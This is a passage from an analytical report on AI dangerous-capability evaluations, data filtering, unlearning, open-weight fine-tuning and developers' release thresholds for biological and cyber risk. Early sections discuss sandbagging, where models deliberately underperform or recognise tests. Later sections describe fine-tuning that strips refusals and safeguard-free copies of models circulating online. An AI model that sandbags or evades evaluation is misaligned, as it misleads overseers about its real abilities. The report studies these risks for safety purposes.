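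Clymer and colleagues assume that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability a model has. Given these results, that assumption looks fairly safe when testers have good examples of the dangerous task. When they have none and rely on reinforcement learning, a low score may mean that the model resisted training. Taylor and colleagues add that their own successes may give too optimistic a picture, because a password-locked model could be easier to unlock than one that holds back in pursuit of a goal.

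### How much sandbagging matters when people are the danger

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give the standard worry: a model with very high hacking ability underperforms in its tests, and the developer classes it as a medium risk. They break the probability of harm from a scheming model into three factors:

P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

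The experiments on test recognition and on training models to hold back mostly concern the first factor. They show that models have some of the abilities needed for sandbagging, but they give much less evidence about whether an ordinary model would use them.

One argument for worrying less about hidden abilities builds on Barnett and Thiergart's point that human attackers can misuse only the abilities they can draw out. If a professional team that can retrain a model fails to draw out its knowledge of virology, a novice typing questions is unlikely to succeed. This argument fails if the model holds back only in tests, because an ordinary user then gets the full ability without any effort. It also fails if an attacker has a worked example and can train the model, as with an open-weight release.

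A second argument is that there is little evidence of natural sandbagging. Cedar, Oak and the models that resisted reinforcement learning all held back because researchers had trained them to. When Jang and colleagues instructed the same open model to do badly, instead of training it to, it regained its ability within 150 training steps on both coding tests. They also found that current frontier models can reason about holding back if they learn enough about their training, but seldom act on that reasoning consistently. Taylor and colleagues describe sandbagging mainly as a risk from future systems, and think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models doing it.

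Under-elicitation, by contrast, has already caused tests to greatly understate the abilities of released models. For a developer deciding about misuse today, a falsely reassuring score is more likely to come from too small a test budget than from sandbagging. That could change as models get better at recognising tests. A model can also conceal an ability without having hidden goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers may cause sandbagging by accident if they try to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method that only teaches the model not to show it.

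## Removing dangerous knowledge from models

An inability argument would last longer if developers could create the inability on purpose. If models never learned virology, their programming and mathematics might improve without bringing each new model closer to the biological threshold. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering the training data, which means removing dangerous documents before training. They can also try unlearning, which means training a model further to erase dangerous knowledge it has already learned.

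Filtering applies mainly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

### Training a model without the dangerous papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test the effects of filtering training data. The team came from the AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The models differed in how much of their training data was dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

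The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of the documents passed this search. A small classifier then estimated how likely each of the rest was to contain the unwanted material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

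O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

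| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

On the version with separate options, the strict filter reduced the model's score to chance. On the multiple-choice version, it removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, but the scores don't show how much. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the team stopped training it once it reached 50% on the original test.

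Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

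Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can make a poor filter. They compared several methods on sample documents written by a language model, and a large Claude model with written instructions was the most accurate. But when they used it as a second check on documents their smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the samples. A developer therefore has to test the trained model rather than rely on the classifier's accuracy.

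### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer can apply it to a finished model. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training on dangerous text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text and preserves it on harmless text. In ordinary tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

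Filtering held up better than circuit breaking when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back into the models. They trained the models on two passes through 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Earlier protections added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons.

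Wikipedia could not have taught the model the missing virology, so circuit breaking must have left much of it in place. Taylor and colleagues warn about this kind of accidental sandbagging. Filtering gives better evidence of inability. Several researchers, including Buhl and colleagues, argue that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether.

How much protection 10,000 steps gives depends on which resources an attacker lacks. The retraining took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $150 at the price Wei and colleagues paid in their hacking study. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database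 of biomedical research. Choosing the right papers would be hard for a novice but not for a state laboratory.

Later work has tried to make removed knowledge harder to restore by retraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined the two methods by interleaving gradient ascent on unwanted text with ordinary pretraining on filtered data. In a one-billion-parameter model, undoing the combination took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Retraining a model of this size takes little computing, so the increase matters mainly if suitable text is scarce. The experiment also suppressed medical knowledge in general, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and few developers would want their models to lose that.

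Teaching a model falsehoods has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with incorrect facts and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

### Supplying the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking usually failed even with the abstract, so the two methods protect against different attacks. But no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

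O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a fact, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This is a good reply when the user needs one fact, but a weaker one when the task is to find, compare and combine dozens of papers, which is where a novice would most want help.

A more capable model may also be able to work out the knowledge its developer removed. Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, worries in a separate post that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". If he is right, filtering only delays the failure of the inability argument.

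The length of the delay probably depends on the field. A model cannot easily deduce the result of a particular experiment, but it may be able to work out why a standard procedure failed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and does little against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is a poor candidate for filtering because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. Anthropic describes a similar problem for GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities. Some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on a frontier-sized model or used it in any version of Claude.

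### Larger models and lost biology

The leading open-weight models are far larger than the models in these experiments. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 160 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Encouragingly, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering reduced larger models' performance in the unwanted field more than smaller models'. But the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the finding does not show how quickly a large model would relearn the material.

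Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, which models proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. When the protein-model researchers began their study, nobody had tested how well such exclusions withstand retraining.

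Filtering can also remove useful biology. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded 8.4% of pretraining documents, but the classifier rated only 0.94% as more likely than not to contain the unwanted material. By that measure, about eight of every nine discarded documents were probably harmless. The general tests showed almost no damage, but they cover topics such as law, history and common sense, so they would not show whether a model had become less useful to a vaccine researcher. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when their filter was too aggressive.

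A company that hosts its own model can recover some of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version that can search a database of the removed material. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, so it has to choose one level of biological knowledge for everyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities but notes the cost, the errors and the harm to data quality. Outsiders can seldom check what companies have done. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune in 2025 that the companies "are incredibly secretive". O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

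### Why open-weight models depend on inability

A company that hosts its model can monitor conversations, block answers and ban users, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without these protections. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

The refusals built into the model do not last either. Cornelißen reported in *Amazon Ergo* (2026) that Ergo's licence forbids users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards, but versions without them were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, one day after Ergo's release. The model's size is a modest obstacle, since even the smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the latest data-centre chips. A novice could still rent the hardware or find a company that hosts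 an altered copy, and no one can make that company monitor its users.

This leaves the developer with few arguments, because users can switch off controls and train away good behaviour. It can argue that the model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, even after hostile retraining, or that the release adds little risk because similar models are already public. The second argument can justify a long series of small steps, each no worse than the last, that ends with a dangerous model available to everyone.

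### OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both arguments when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

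The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward answers to forbidden requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public datasets, OpenAI's own datasets and a new set of laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

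They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High capability. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

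The results for hacking were clearer. Retraining improved the model's performance on professional-level exercises slightly at most, and the model never succeeded in any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits and giving up too early.

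This is stronger evidence than most inability arguments have, because the testers attacked the model with OpenAI's best training methods and a large budget. But the biology conclusion depends on the judgement that o3 was below High. OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below that threshold. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their datasets were small and their supporting software basic. They did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, an obvious step for an attacker with the budget they assumed.

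To assess how much risk gpt-oss added, the researchers compared a retrained version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, usually by a small margin. The researchers had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated the added risk.

The study also offers some evidence about training data at a larger scale. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out dangerous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability which had not had its biology data reduced in this way. This suggests that partial reductions achieve little. It does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset leaves many facts in place.

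OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss if this argument fails, and people will use their copies with whatever software and training methods appear later. Wallace and colleagues warn that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability.

### The leading open-weight models of 2026

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological ability in Claude Opus 4, so by that estimate open models of similar ability would have arrived by May 2026. Developers of the strongest open models therefore face a harder task than OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

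Along with Beam's test scores, Reflection AI published an overall judgement that the model's effect is "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It reports that outside evaluations, where applicable, supported this judgement. But Beam had no tools during its knowledge tests, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in their biology model to web browsing and the removal of refusals. An attacker might therefore get considerably more from Beam than its scores suggest.

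Reflection AI's comparison also gives outside evidence about Kimi K3, including the high biology scores described earlier. It does not cover the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Amazon's launch post (2026) compares how well those two models and Ergo do useful work. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, Ergo 74.2% and Mistral Large 4 59.1%. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4% and OpenAI's older closed model GPT-5.5 scored 55.3%.

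Such scores cannot support an inability argument, and they weaken one about hacking, since a model that writes software well already has many of the skills involved. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's safety framework to assess an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite, for dangerous abilities in areas that included weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. That assessment cannot replace one of Ergo, because Ergo is a different model and anyone can retrain it.

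A study like OpenAI's would also be harder to interpret for these models. Wallace and colleagues could compare gpt-oss with o3, a more capable model that OpenAI already considered safe enough. If an open model outperforms o3 in biology, that comparison can't show that it is safe, and its maker would have to show directly that a retrained copy could not help a novice build a weapon.

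## Release decisions on biological and chemical weapons

When an inability argument fails, a company that hosts its own model can still release it with safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done this since May 2025 because of the risk of biological and chemical weapons, in most cases without establishing that the model was dangerous.

A developer that tests a model against a threshold may conclude that the model is below it, that the model has crossed it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The third conclusion is enough to rule out an inability argument, and it is the basis for most of the decisions in the table. Quotation marks show the developers' own words.

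| Model | Main evidence | Conclusion | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Planning trial, expert testers, knowledge tests | "could no longer confidently rule out" help to people with basic scientific training | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | The same | Below the threshold | ASL-2 |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | Safeguards for High capability |
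| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Google's early-warning tests | Warning level reached, capability level left open | Extra protections as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Trials with people, expert testers, automated tests | Lower threshold not ruled out; judged below the upper one | ASL-3 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The same, plus the RNA design task | CB-1: "hard to be confident"; CB-2: not passed | Improved filters, no general release |
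| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | The same, plus the crop-disease exercise | Treated as CB-1; "near the border" of CB-2 but not over it | CB-1 protections, plus limits on advanced biology |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Expert testers, a second crop-disease exercise, automated tests | Treated as CB-1; "does not cross" CB-2 | The same as in June |

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) places Claude Sonnet 4 below the threshold but does not rule out that Claude Opus 4 has reached it. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to decide which set of protections each model needed, and it chose the stronger set for Opus 4. Anthropic later called this choice precautionary.

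Anthropic therefore released two models on the same day with a different argument for each. It argued that Sonnet 4 was too weak to be dangerous. For Opus 4 it made a safeguards argument. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the model's protections meet the standard in the company's policy.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later. The model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability, but it could also carry out long research tasks, operate websites and run code. OpenAI explains in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

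Google reached the same position with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons longer before answering. Google sets warning levels below its capability levels to give itself time to respond. Deep Think reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added protections while it kept studying whether the model had reached the capability level.

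Within three months, three companies found that they could no longer make the inability argument, but their decisions are not independent evidence. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists SecureBio's virology test among the benchmarks that developers use most. If that test overstates what models can do for a novice, it could have pushed all three companies towards caution.

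By Epoch AI's count, automatically graded quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values these quizzes because outsiders can roughly interpret the scores, which they can seldom do with other tests. But once models score near the maximum, a developer that relies on the quizzes has little evidence left that its model has not reached a threshold.

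Outsiders can learn less from later precautionary decisions than from the first ones. Building protections for Opus 4 was a large project, and Anthropic is unlikely to have undertaken it without real doubt about the model. Once the protections existed, applying them to the next model took much less work. In September 2025, only the Opus 4 family had Anthropic's classifier guards, which are separate models that block dangerous content in conversations. Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model, received ASL-3 protections later that year. This could mean Anthropic had become more worried, or only that it had less reason to risk going without protections it had already built.

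### From "cannot rule out" to "has"

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that no longer assigns a safety level to each model, though "ASL-3" remains as a name for a set of protections. Anthropic said in April that it would still report which thresholds a model had crossed, but would put more weight on its overall estimate of risk and less on whether a particular test could rule a capability in or out.

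CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, covers roughly the danger that Anthropic had been unable to rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic's statements about CB-1 became firmer during 2026. In April, Anthropic wrote of Mythos Preview that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 repeated this doubt but added that Anthropic would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

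When developers first used inability arguments, they released a model unless its tests suggested it was dangerous. By June 2026, Anthropic had reversed this burden of proof. It assumed that its best models could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and no result from its usual tests was likely to change that assumption.

By September, Anthropic no longer expressed this doubt when summarizing its conclusion. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, the company judges "that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, however, Anthropic again says that it is difficult to be fully confident, describes its treatment of the model as conservative, and concludes from the automated tests only that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

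The cautious wording is closer to the evidence. Nobody has shown a novice making a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, and the one large laboratory trial, which used models from 2025, found no clear benefit on its main measure. Models have improved a lot since then, so CB-1 capability is quite plausible. But the firmer wording was not based on a new laboratory experiment with novices, and someone who reads only the summary could easily think it was.

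Anthropic has little practical reason to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it would apply the same protections either way. It says in its system cards that it may spend less time on the question once those protections are in place. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it leaves outsiders knowing less about how much harm could follow if the protections failed.

### Models that developers still call too weak

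Anthropic can still argue inability for models well behind the frontier, such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which it still kept under ASL-2 in February 2026. For its strongest models, it argues inability only for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It made this argument for Mythos Preview in its April assessment. The biologists in its trial all left critical gaps in their plans, but experts in weapons defence consistently built largely feasible scenarios with the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview multiplied abilities that people already had but did not give them new ones, citing the model's limited scientific reasoning, poor strategic judgement and difficulty in telling promising hypotheses from bad ones.

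This kind of claim is weaker than the original inability argument. Anthropic argued only that Mythos Preview could not supply the expertise a weapons programme needs, and it left open how much the model might speed up people who already had that expertise.

CB-2 is also the threshold where a developer most needs the inability argument to hold. A classifier guard can stop a novice who types questions into a website, but the teams of most concern for novel weapons may work for states. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the protections, for instance by stealing the model. It did not think states were making this a priority. But if a model can replace the world's leading weapons specialists, the developer's classifiers can't stop someone with a stolen copy from using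 those abilities.

### A reworded threshold

As of April 2026, a model met Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met the threshold because they made scientists more productive in general. It had meant a larger amount of help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text.

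Version 3.3 of the policy revised the threshold, so a model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company terms, notes that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The entry bases its account on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published on 28 May, twelve days before it released Mythos 5.

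The new text no longer requires a weapon far worse than COVID-19, only one with the potential for catastrophic harm. But the model now has to replace an expert, so speeding up a team that already has one does not count. Mowshowitz thinks replacement is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering it alone.

This difference matters for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks the model can probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams in developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to be significant help, so under the April wording, read literally, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed CB-2 if the weapons were destructive enough.

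Anthropic can fairly say that it announced its intention in April, before Mythos 5 was public, and that a threshold almost every good model crosses is useless for deciding which ones need special treatment. Still, the company that builds the models also decides what the threshold meant. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a clear danger that falls short of one. He would prefer developers to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

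### Mythos 5 at the border

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, has extra protections for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on this model "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than earlier ones. It gave three main reasons to think that the model might have crossed the threshold:

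- In the crop-disease exercise, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better overall than teams with specialists.
- Mythos 5 was the best model at predicting which altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble properly. Earlier models did worse when researchers gave them data from a different variety of the virus, but Mythos 5 was not misled.
- Expert testers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said that it did work for which they would otherwise have hired a specialist.

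However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new. The model also tended to accept a user's framing. In outside testing, it often detected a flaw planted in a request but carried out the request anyway, whereas a world-class specialist would presumably object.

Anthropic also argued from general experience that AI models tend to do better on well-defined tests than in real work, and that getting the best science out of them takes both scientific knowledge and skill with the models. This is a reason to discount high test scores, but it is less reassuring about a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both skills.

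Anthropic could not test whether any of the biological designs from these exercises would work. Graders could find flaws on paper, but they could not confirm that a design without visible flaws would work, or that a flaw they had found would make the design fail.

The company decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but restricted it as if that were still partly uncertain. It suspected the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with advanced biological research, new filters pass the request to the latest Claude Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full abilities.

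This arrangement relies on a second, less obvious inability argument, because passing a question to another model reduces the danger only if that model is substantially less capable. In June the two models differed somewhat in capability, at least on SecureBio's virology test, where Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47.

By September, the gap between the fallback model and the stronger model had nearly closed. If Fable 5.1 follows the same rule, Opus 5 answers the advanced biology questions that users ask it. Opus 5 scored only 0.03 below Mythos 5.1 on the updated virology test, and the two did about equally well at predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a weaker model and gives it narrower protections. These tests may miss the abilities in which it is weaker, but they give little reason to think that switching to Opus 5 still withholds much capability.

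Anthropic rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic supports this rating with numerical estimates in its August 2026 risk report. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor attempts to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is used, deliberately or by accident.

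Multiplying the three ranges gives between 0.0005% and 0.2% for one actor making one attempt, and roughly ten times as much for ten such actors. The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, so people who agree that the risk is "low" can still disagree widely about its size. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, especially for accidental release. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides, which is the quantity in dispute.

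### Outside reviews of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic was more confident about Mythos 5.1 than about Mythos 5, although the newer model was slightly more capable. Mythos 5.1 had the same weaknesses as Mythos 5 and two more that Anthropic considered disqualifying. It rarely invented citations but sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, a mistake that only someone familiar with the field would notice. Its laboratory plans also ignored stated limits on space and staff.

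A second crop-disease exercise was also more reassuring than the first. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, the change from June could easily be due to chance.

Outside reviewers who had only the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But they criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, including the number of experts it used. They estimated that the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated its help at zero.

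Small panels make it hard for a model to register as dangerous. Anthropic's April signal for CB-2 required top marks from at least three experts, which is half of a panel of six and all of a panel of three. Even if a third of all experts in the field would give a model top marks, a random panel of six would include at least three of them only about 32% of the time.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget on the RNA task. The model could use a million tokens, which cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that such work pays $150 to $250 an hour. By those figures, the human budget was 6 to 15 times the model's, though the reviewers' own estimate was 2 to 10 times.

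A comparison of costs does not show that the model would have done better with a larger budget, but Anthropic's own results suggest that it might have. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a second version of the task, where it had twice as many tokens, 24 hours instead of two, and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, so the larger budget alone may not explain the gain. The reviewers asked the company to publish scores at several budgets, which would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

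Their most serious complaint was that no outsider had checked the conclusion. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before its release, but Anthropic disclosed no comparable assessment for biology and chemistry. Outside specialists rated the model and graded the exercises, but that is different from independently judging whether all the results, including those the public cannot see, justify the decision.

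The reviewers cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of the kind of review they wanted. They argued that an assessor should, at a minimum, see all the non-public data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They recommended such a review for every major release. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so.

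An independent check matters more for CB-2 than it did for CB-1 in 2025. Mistaken caution costs money and annoys users, but a developer that wrongly concludes a model is below the threshold leaves people exposed to a danger it has told them is absent.

### Whether developers overstate or understate the danger

Sceptics think developers have been too quick to treat their models as dangerous. In December 2024, a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities reviewed the research and concluded that current language models and biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk". Anthropic acknowledges that its own staff debate how large the risk is.

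Model safeguards also often restrict well-meaning use of AI in computational biology, according to interviews reported in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that Fable 5 routes to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

The 2024 review is poor evidence about current models. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the review cited an OpenAI exercise and a Claude 3 safety report from earlier that year, and that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. The sceptics' stronger evidence is the laboratory trial, in which most novices failed with or without a model.

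There is some evidence that people try to misuse the models. McPhillips reported for CNN in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. It described five cases in detail, involving subjects such as bird flu and new toxins, in which users had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. These cases show that users try to get around the controls, but not that they wanted weapons or that Claude's help would have been decisive. The same research can serve medicine, and a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve would also have to hide to use Claude.

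The opposite criticism is that the evidence is biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes this argument about CB-2 and proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds. It notes that developers already make many decisions in a grey area, as when Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to a model it had judged to be below CB-2.

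Several features of Anthropic's tests would make them understate the risk. A team that has 16 hours to plan something that would take a real programme years will almost certainly leave gaps, and graders count each gap against the model. The experts also tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed. Anthropic suspects that this version showed some of the model's weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence. Other features would make the tests overstate the risk, since plans that look feasible on paper often fail in practice and the testers included experts with far more knowledge than most attackers.

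Both criticisms can be right, because they apply to different thresholds. For CB-1, Anthropic assumes that a strong model has the capability unless someone proves otherwise, so its errors will mostly be false alarms. For CB-2, it looks for signs that a model can replace an expert, and if they are mixed, it concludes that the model is below the threshold. If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for Opus 4 in May 2025, when failing to rule out a danger was enough, it would probably have classified Mythos 5 as CB-2.

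## Release decisions on cyberattacks and automated AI research

In biology, developers first argued that their models were too weak to be dangerous, then admitted that they could not be sure, and most still hold that position. OpenAI made the same change for cyberattacks in February 2026, but by September it had direct evidence that a newer model had crossed its highest cyberattack threshold. For AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic still argue that their models are not capable enough, although Anthropic is less confident than before.

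### OpenAI's tests for cyberattack

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. The model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI reviewed past incidents of severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently.

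OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) pairs these skills with three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag exercises; Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks; and CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications to measure consistency. A model has to do well on all three before OpenAI considers a High rating. This makes sense if every severe attack needs all three skills, but one misleadingly low score can keep a dangerous model below the threshold. If a model with High capability had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all three only 51% of the time.

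The table also includes two tests by the security firm Irregular. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and in FrontierCyber models look for flaws in real software and hardware.

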